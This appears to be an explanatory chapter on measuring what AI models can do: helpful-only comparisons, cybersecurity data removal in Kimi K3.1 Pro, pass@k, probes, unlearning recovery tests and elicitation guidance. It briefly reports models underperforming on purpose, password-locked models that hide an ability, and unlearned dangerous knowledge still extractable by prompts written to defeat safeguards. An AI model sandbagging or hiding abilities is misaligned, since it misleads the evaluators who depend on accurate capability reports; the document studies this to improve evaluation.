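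Misaligned behaviour in a helpful-only model doesn't show that the model knows less. An evaluator can test for lost knowledge directly by comparing the helpful-only model with the released one on questions that both answer. In the example, the released model got 49 of 70 such questions right. If the helpful-only model gets 48 of the same 70 right, and mostly the same ones, its answers to the 10 refused questions are reasonable evidence about what the released model knows. If it gets only 35 right, the training has changed too much for the comparison to be useful. Even a close match is not conclusive, because the training might affect sensitive subjects more than others.

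A low score from a helpful-only model is weaker evidence than a high one. A high score on free-answer questions shows that the ability survived the training, so the released model probably has it too. A low score may mean that the model never had the ability, that the training damaged it or that the model still holds back. Models can also underperform deliberately, and a refusal count would miss this because the wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

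### Removing an ability instead of withholding it

Refusals and filters leave the model's ability in place. A developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring the ability by removing the relevant material from the training data. In the formula s = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, a refusal raises *m*, the share of the model's abilities that the test masks, while successful removal lowers *a*, the ability itself.

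AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed data related to cybersecurity from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, but kept general programming. For an open-weight model, removing the data has an advantage over a provider's filter, which does nothing once people run the model on their own computers.

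In Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills scored 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%.

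So the cuts left most of the ability in place. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls 81% a high figure for a model that anyone will be able to download. One likely reason the ability remained is that the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and removing data from the later training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. General programming skill probably also helps with finding software flaws.

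It is less certain that the cuts caused the 9.5-point drop. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 18 and 7), so the test may have had as few as 21 tasks. If it did, the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro differed by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. With 63 tasks, they would have differed by six, which is less likely to be chance.

The scoring could also understate a real effect. Maier notes that a model got credit for a task if it succeeded within three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. These figures are only a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty. Still, a model can become noticeably less reliable while its best-of-three score changes little.

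A lower score after data removal could come from refusals as well as from lost ability. To tell which, an evaluator has to count each version's refusals on the same tasks. If neither version refuses, refusals did not cause the drop, but the released model may still have knowledge that it does not use. Retraining can help reveal that knowledge.

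## Looking for an ability that the answers do not show

Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nothing and has all the tokens it needs, it may have hacking abilities that its answers do not show. An evaluator can look for them by asking the same question many times, ranking possible answers instead of having the model produce one, reading the model's internal activations, or training the model a little more and testing it again. Each method can find abilities that a single answer misses, but each can also give a false positive because of luck, the measuring tool or the extra training.

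### Many attempts at the same question

Suppose a model gets the flour question right 70% of the time. If its attempts are independent and *p* is its chance of success on each, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each answer independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that all *k* answers are right is pᵏ, which some papers write as passᵏ. When p is 0.7, a model given four attempts has a 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99.2% chance of at least one right answer (pass@k) and a 0.7⁴ = 24.0% chance of four. Someone worried about misuse may care more about pass@k, because an attacker can keep trying. A business that runs each invoice through a model only once needs the model to be right every time.

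Evaluators usually estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts, *n*. If *c* of them are right, the standard estimate, given for example in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With 3 right answers in 10 attempts, pass@4 comes to 1 − 35/210 = 83%. Putting 3/10 straight into the simpler formula gives 76%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

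Two models with the same average score can differ greatly on these measures. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with one that always gets the same half right and the other half wrong. Both score 50% on single attempts. With four attempts per question, the inconsistent model gets 94% of questions right at least once (its pass@4) but only 6% right every time. The consistent model scores 50% on both measures.

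*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both measures in a Google DeepMind benchmark of easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. All five reached 100% on family pass@4, but they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%, on the measure that requires consistent success across a family.

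Occasional slips could produce most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The gap was much wider for weaker models. Across 12 representative models, consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, but family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, so pass@4 alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

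Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. This left out questions that those models always got right, so the figures don't show how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text.

### Lucky guesses and lucky checks

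Guessing inflates pass@k quickly. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of at least one right answer in four attempts, and a 99% chance in 16. Free-form answers reduce this problem only if there are many plausible ones. Dragoi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% on a set of probability problems after 8,192 attempts, but the answers could take only 30 values. Random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 attempts 97% of the time.

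The possibility of lucky guesses matters for a debate about reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding right answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the untrained ones. Part of its evidence is that the untrained model often matches or beats the trained one when both get very many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns that the success rate on one attempt and the success rate within 256 attempts can move in opposite directions after training. If the successes that come only after many attempts are guesses, though, they are not evidence that the untrained model could reason its way to the answer.

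Dragoi and colleagues therefore propose counting the questions that a model gets right in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problems, the untrained model got 14.9% of questions right in at least 20% of its attempts, but only 1.1% right in at least 80%. After one kind of reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 33.6% and 23.3%, so the training at least made the model far more reliable.

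A threshold can also discard real but rare successes. It is better to compare the success rate on each question with the rate expected from guessing. A 5% success rate shows little if there are 30 possible answers, since guessing gives 3.3%, but it would be impressive if the answer were a ten-digit number.

Another remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. A language model judges the reasoning, so the measure's reliability depends on how accurately that model judges.

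Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three such judges by planting errors in 720 correct solutions. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% when the researchers changed one number in the middle of each solution but left the final answer correct. Two of the judges became much stricter when the final answer was wrong, so they were mostly checking the answer. The judges did hardly better when the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, which is harder to overlook than a single wrong number. Anyone who uses such a judge should first measure how many planted errors it catches.

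Weak tests are a separate problem because they can accept wrong answers, however carefully the evaluator counts attempts. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 5% of the time and a faulty program that passes the tests another 5% of the time. In 50 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of passing at least once, but on average half of its passing programs are faulty, no matter how many attempts it makes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed two popular coding benchmarks and ran them through much more thorough tests. They found that weaker models' passing programs were faulty more often. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts only valid proofs, so even one success in thousands of attempts is good evidence of ability.

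*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the task was to write software that simulates fluid flow. This normally means dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow in each cell. A 134-line program with no grid got full marks by using the exact solutions printed in the task description and setting one of the required error measures to zero. But of the 28 faults the researchers found in the tests, 24 made the tests reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work, so a strict test can also hide an ability.

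### Ranking answers instead of producing them

A model that almost never writes the right answer, even over many attempts, may still treat it differently from wrong answers when given them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher.

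They scored the answers in several ways, including the probability that the model would write the answer, the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct, and the output of a probe trained on the model's internal activations. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

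| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing an answer ranks the right answer higher in three of the pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

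Across all questions, the probe measured more knowledge than the best of the other scores. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

Even 1,000 failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks a fact. But ranking candidate answers can overstate what the model knows. With ten wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in 11. An evaluator can estimate the effect of luck by adding a plausible wrong answer that the model also never wrote and counting how often it comes first.

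Ranking also measures recognition, as a multiple-choice test does. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the list had always included the right answer, but someone who doesn't already know the right answer can't add it.

A better prompt may bring out some of this knowledge without a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the preceding text in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

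The definitions create part of that gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if it passed all four of another set. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though all the tasks were equally hard. Comparing similar questions gives better evidence. When models had to answer freely, they did worse on reversed questions, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played. They did no worse on reversed questions in multiple choice, so they could recognise some answers they failed to recall.

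### Reading the model's activations

The largest gaps in *Inside-Out* depend on a probe, so it matters what a probe can and cannot show. To build one, an evaluator follows these steps:

1. Collect examples with known labels, such as valid and invalid conclusions.
2. Run the model on each example and save its activations, a long list of numbers, from one layer at one token.
3. Fit a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
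4. Test the classifier on examples whose content differs from the training examples.

A probe can learn the task itself, which makes the model seem to have an ability it lacks. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. Suppose a probe has to tell true from false sentences about cities. In the control task, the evaluator assigns each city to "red" or "blue" at random and trains the same kind of probe to predict the colour. The model contains no information about these colours, so a probe that predicts them well in new sentences has memorised which city goes with which colour. If the probe scores 95% on truth and 93% on colours, the truth score shows very little about the model. If it scores 95% on truth but only 55% on colours, the probe is much more likely to be reading something the model had already computed.

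A probe can also pick up clues in the wording. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) controlled for this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from sets of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%.

A probe trained on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.96. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers always tested the probe on a logical structure that was missing from its training data. A simple measure of shared words reached 0.76, so the wording contained clues, but the probe still reached 0.90 on invalid conclusions made from almost exactly the same words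 as the valid ones.

Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the model's output probabilities. Without any probe, the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. But the model favoured "yes" so strongly that it answered "yes" even to the conclusions it scored lowest. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This is close to the 80% that signal detection theory predicts for a model with that AUC (a d′ of about 1.7) and no bias towards either answer. Putting four solved examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 82%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the probe did barely better than the output scores (0.989 against 0.980).

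A bias towards one answer can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a ranking unchanged. The tasks also differ, as Villuri and colleagues gave the model everything it needed in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues tested recall of obscure facts. Researchers should compare a probe with the model's own output probabilities before calling any knowledge hidden.

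Villuri and colleagues also tried a task where the model probably had no hidden ability. The model was given a series of moves that an ant made on a grid and had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. The wrong positions were correct answers to other questions, so the position alone gave no clue. On long paths, the probe reached only 0.58 and the output scores 0.54. Because the probe found almost nothing here, its positive results on other tasks are more believable.

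Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might read the length of a question from the activations even though length does not affect the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, an evaluator can alter the activations along the direction the probe reads and check whether the answers change as predicted.

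Probes can miss knowledge too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes did poorly on models treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Prompts written to defeat the safeguards could still extract the information from those models. The knowledge was still in the models' parameters, and an evaluator has to change those parameters to look for it there.

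### Training on some facts and testing on others

Suppose a model scores 30% on chemistry questions, and 70% after training on a few hundred more. The training may have taught it chemistry, or only to use chemistry it had already learned. The evaluator can't tell which from the score, and so has to choose training material that could not have taught the answers.

Deeb and Roger did this to test unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. They used facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Retraining on the first group can't teach the model the second, so a model that can then recall the second group must have kept those facts through unlearning.

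After each of the three unlearning methods, retraining Llama 3 8B brought its accuracy on knowledge from its original training back to at least 88% of what the model reached with the same retraining but no unlearning. This held as long as the method had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. The methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the untreated model scores 60% on four-option questions and the treated one scores 53%, the ratio is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 35 and 28 points, a ratio of 80%. Without this correction, a model that had lost every fact would still score about 25%, an apparent recovery of 42%.

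Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining did not teach the answers. They invented pairs of names and birth years, trained a model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The model had not seen any of the pairs before this training. Its best score across many training settings was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Picking the best of many results would push a guessing model's score above 25%.

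They also ran the opposite check on a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it the birth years using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them using only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The method can therefore detect hidden knowledge, but a failure to recover facts would not prove they were gone. A model might hide each fact separately, so that recovering some would not help recover others. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

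### Comparing with a model that never saw the material

When testing for skills or related facts, an evaluator needs to know how much the retraining would teach a model that lacked them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the same design and amount of text, but filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on that subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

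The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which could not teach them the dangerous biology. Models with safeguards added after training quickly regained their scores, so the safeguards had only hidden the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change. This test takes little compute, and an evaluator can run it without any dangerous material.

When a filtered twin is available, the evaluator can give three models the same retraining and compare them on new questions. Suppose the original model scores 80%, the model under suspicion 75% and the model that never saw the material 30%. The share of the original advantage that the suspect model has kept is

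(75 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 90%

Subtracting the ignorant model's score removes the points that come from guessing and from whatever the retraining taught. Moonshot has a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts, which can serve as the original. But Kimi K3 can't serve as the ignorant model, because it already had some of the skill.

Even this comparison can go wrong if the questions contain clues. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest option scored 46%, where chance is 25%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options together. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, and the scores often went up, even though false statements can't have taught the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text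 made the models more attuned to biology and so better at using clues in the questions. A higher score after retraining therefore doesn't prove that a model has recovered facts.

### Training across answer formats

Extra training can also show whether a model fails in one answer format because it lacks the knowledge. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. They trained GLM4-9B on some of the questions and tested it on others. The table shows the share of test questions it solved.

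| Training | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Open | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Four formats for a random 30% of questions | 51.6% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Four formats for all questions | 52.7% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The multiple-choice-only version is the important control because it used the same underlying questions as the other versions and as many training examples as the 30% version. If the gains had come from learning the facts in the training questions, this version should have improved on open questions too. It improved by more than five percentage points on multiple choice and by one on true-or-false questions, but not on the other two formats. The model apparently already had some of the knowledge it needed for the open test questions, and practice with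 other formats helped it use that knowledge. The 19.6% figure is less well controlled, because training on all four formats for every question used about twice as many examples as the control.

Liu and colleagues also report that the share of questions the model solved in at least one format rose from 76.7% to 92.2%. Guessing matters here too, because a model that knows nothing and guesses independently would solve half of the true-or-false questions and about 16% of the four-option ones, and therefore 58% of questions in at least one format. The gains on fill-in-the-blank and open questions are smaller, about eight percentage points each, but much harder to get by luck.

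## Combining tests that rule out different explanations

Changing the answer format, raising the token limit or training the model further can each rule out one explanation for a score, but others remain. A model that scores 45% on a four-option test might be guessing, favouring one letter or running out of tokens. To find out which, an evaluator needs tests whose results would differ depending on the explanation. Garner, Hake and Eriksen's converging operations (1956) use the same approach.

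### Choosing the tests

Suppose a model gets 90 of 200 recipe questions right (45%) when it has to choose among four options and reply with one letter. An evaluator who wants to know whether it can scale recipes can proceed as follows:

1. State the claim, with its conditions and a threshold. For example: "With room to write out its working, the model can scale a recipe correctly on at least 80% of new questions."
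2. List the other explanations for the score, including ones that would make it too high.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts for each available test, before running any of them.
4. Run the tests whose predictions differ most, starting with the cheapest.
5. Drop the explanations whose predictions failed. If two are left, look for a test on which they disagree.

The table gives the predictions for five common tests. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

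| Explanation | Rotate the options | Hide the question | Ask for a free answer | Raise the token limit | Read and regrade the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Choice keeps changing | About 25% | Score falls | No change | No sound working |
| Letter bias | Same letter in every order | One letter dominates | Bias disappears | No change | Any working may support another option |
| Clues in the options | Same answer in every order | Above 25% | Score falls | No change | Working eliminates options |
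| Output limit | Cut off in every order | – | Still cut off | Score rises | Replies stop early |
| Refusal | Declined in every order | – | Still declined | No change | Refusals or filter codes |
| Grader error | – | – | – | No change | Score changes |
| Real lack of ability | Choice changes, or is steadily wrong | About 25% | Wrong answers | No change | Complete but wrong |

Rotating the options can't distinguish a model that uses clues from one that scales the recipe, so the evaluator also has to hide the question. A real lack of ability is the hardest explanation to confirm, because an obstacle the evaluator hasn't thought of could produce the same row of results.

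Suppose the model scores 26% with the question hidden, so clues in the options explain little of its score. When the evaluator rotates the options, the model picks D in all four orders on 70 of the 200 questions. When it can write out its working and answer in its own words, people mark 168 of its answers as right (84%). The claim holds, but the last test changed two things: it removed the letters and let the model write out its working. The evaluator can separate these by keeping the letters and letting the model write its working first. If it then scores 82%, the main problem was that it had no room to work, and it probably picked D when it couldn't finish the sum.

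### Why agreement can add little

Several tests can agree because they share a flaw. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It multiplies the odds that a model has an ability by

P(result | model has the ability) / P(result | model lacks it)

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model has an ability. A model with the ability passes a test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 30% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 75%. If the model also passes a second test with the same pass rates but unrelated errors, the odds triple again to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

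Now suppose both tests use the same options, and models without the ability pass because of clues in those options. A model that passed the first test this way will probably pass the second too, say 80% of the time. The second pass then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by only 0.9/0.8 ≈ 1.1, and the probability rises from 75% to 77%.

Adding more tests with the same flaw helps only up to a point. If the flaw has a chance *c* of letting a model without the ability pass every test, passing them all multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by at most 1/*c*. With *c* = 20% and even starting odds, the probability that the model has the ability can't exceed 83%, which is lower than after passing the two tests with unrelated errors.

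### Separating abilities from formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to see how much of the agreement between tests comes from the method they share. A researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts the correlations between all the measurements in a table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. With AI models, the traits can be abilities and the methods answer formats. Each correlation shows how similarly two tests rank the same models.

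Here is an invented example for two abilities and two formats. The numbers in brackets show how closely each test's results match when the evaluator repeats it.

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, free answer | Reading, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.92) | | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Arithmetic, free answer | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.91) | |
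| Reading, free answer | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.88) |

The two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.55 and the two reading tests at 0.50, although their formats differ. Tests that differ in both ability and format correlate at only 0.30 and 0.28, so the tests measure something about each ability. But arithmetic and reading correlate at 0.70 when both tests are multiple choice, and at 0.60 when both are free response. In this example, two tests rank models more similarly when they share a format than when they share an ability. An evaluator who used only multiple choice might have concluded that models good at arithmetic are nearly always good at reading.

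Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the results from 48 of them. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks ranked models more alike if they tested the same concept, but scoring answers in the same format had about twice the effect (regression coefficients of 0.138 and 0.275). When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model graded the answers, a shared concept no longer predicted any agreement. This evidence is weaker than a full matrix would give, because nobody designed these benchmarks to test every concept in every format.

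Different abilities were also hard to tell apart. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. One possible reason is that some models are better at almost everything, which the analysis does not control for.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark can measure something other than what it is meant to measure. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable", but a model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in the reports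 that accompany commercial models.

### Several abilities in one benchmark

A benchmark can also mix questions that depend on different abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute released in September 2026, looks for such mixtures with item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. With two abilities, a common form of the model is

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

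θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ show how strongly the question depends on each, and *b* reflects its difficulty. If *a*₁ = 0.2 and *a*₂ = 1.5, one more unit of the first ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.2, and one more unit of the second by about 4.5. The software estimates all these values from which models got which questions right.

Ai2 analyzed results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ depended much more on reasoning than on safety. In WildJailbreak, scores on harmful prompts tracked safety, but scores on harmless prompts, which test for needless refusals, tracked reasoning. In HarmBench, scores on requests for copyrighted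 text were much less related to safety than scores on the other harmful requests.

WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, was more closely related to reasoning, but models that reasoned better tended to score lower on it. Ai2 counted either refusing or failing to give the dangerous answer as success, so a model could score well because it refused or because it didn't know the answer.

The two dimensions partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Six of the 16 tested reasoning and the other ten came from Ai2's own safety suite, so a more varied collection might reveal more abilities. Ai2's result for BBQ agrees with Desai and colleagues', but both studies rely on which models succeed on which questions, so they could share errors. Reading the questions is a more independent check, and the question about the gym supports both studies' conclusion.

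### What successes and failures can prove

One success, such as a computer-checked proof, can show that a model has an ability if the evaluator has ruled out luck, clues and memorised answers. Failures are weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt or tool might have worked.

If a model fails *n* independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*, or about 3% after 100 failures. But this limit applies only to the prompt, tools and settings that the evaluator used. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability until the prompt contained a password. Such a model could fail thousands of times without the password and still succeed on the next attempt with it. The paper adds that people have brought out hidden abilities in other models, sometimes long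 after release.

A model's failure on a task is therefore much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability if specialists spent a month trying to elicit it than if someone spent an afternoon with one prompt. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, better elicitation can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

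Extra effort to draw out an ability can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 63% on average by luck alone. Its expected score on new questions is still 50%. The evaluator therefore has to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the ability on another.

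### What official guidance asks for

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such a split. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US. The paper advises evaluators to explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. It also advises them to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded.

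The split can make the final score imprecise. A test with 200 questions leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score, and with 50 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large test can use a smaller share for tuning. It doesn't say which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.

The AI Security Institute tells its own researchers to start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep test questions out of the material they use for tuning. They have to look for and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

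METR's guide to testing autonomous abilities explains how to estimate what a model could do with better elicitation and how to check that the results are meaningful. It allows evaluators to treat a failure as spurious if a small, general fix would remove it, as when faulty software cuts off the instructions. Misunderstanding a difficult technical idea is a more serious limitation. METR warns that evaluators who wrongly treat failures as spurious may overestimate the model. An evaluator who excuses every failure will always find an ability, so each excuse needs testing, for example by fixing the software and running the task again.

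In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, one of the drafts on evaluation that the US standards agency has published for public comment. The draft has sections on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network builds on it, taking three principles: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles can conflict, since the prompt that best brings out one model's ability may not suit another.

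In a later report on data from 22 leading models, NIST found that a more elaborate statistical method often measured the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) asks for comments on a draft about uplift, or how much an AI system improves what people can do.

### Does an ability exist apart from a way of asking?

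A sceptic might return to strict operationism and say that the recipe model has two separate abilities, one for answering with letters (45%) and one for answering in its own words (84%).

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) begin with the definition they think most researchers use, that a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. This definition allows for failures under other conditions, but it is too generous. For example, if a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding anything.

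Harding and Sharadin therefore require the model to succeed reliably when it "tries", meaning that aiming at the task best explains its output. To check this, an evaluator changes the prompt in some ways that matter to the task and some that don't. The answer should change from 450 grams to 600 if the flour recipe has to feed eight people instead of six, but it should stay the same if the question says "dough" instead of "recipe". A model that only repeats 57 fails this test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers.

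The definition also explains how a model can keep an ability that nobody can use. If a service's filter blocks every harmful answer, the model still has the general ability to produce one, but not as part of that service. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of extra training needed to bring out an ability could measure how hard it is to elicit.

Their procedure discards the replies in which the model didn't try and measures reliability on the rest. This is a weakness because the remaining questions may be easier than the discarded ones, as when refusals are dropped. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also accept that a model's behaviour may not show which task it is performing, and that researchers may then have to study its internal workings.

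A claim about ability has to include conditions, as the sceptic says, but they can cover a range instead of a single prompt. An evaluator might claim that a model can correctly answer at least 80% of recipe-scaling questions in any clear English wording, with at least 500 tokens for working and no tools. This claim predicts results for wordings that nobody has tried, and a test on a random sample of them could prove it wrong. If every wording measured a separate ability, success with ten wordings would give no reason to expect success with an eleventh.

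### What a report should disclose

Many benchmark papers leave out information readers need to judge such claims. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

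The experts also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required a structured format, such as JSON, for at least some answers. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether models can handle the format, allowing retries, and checking any program that extracts the answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. The review also covers only papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review.

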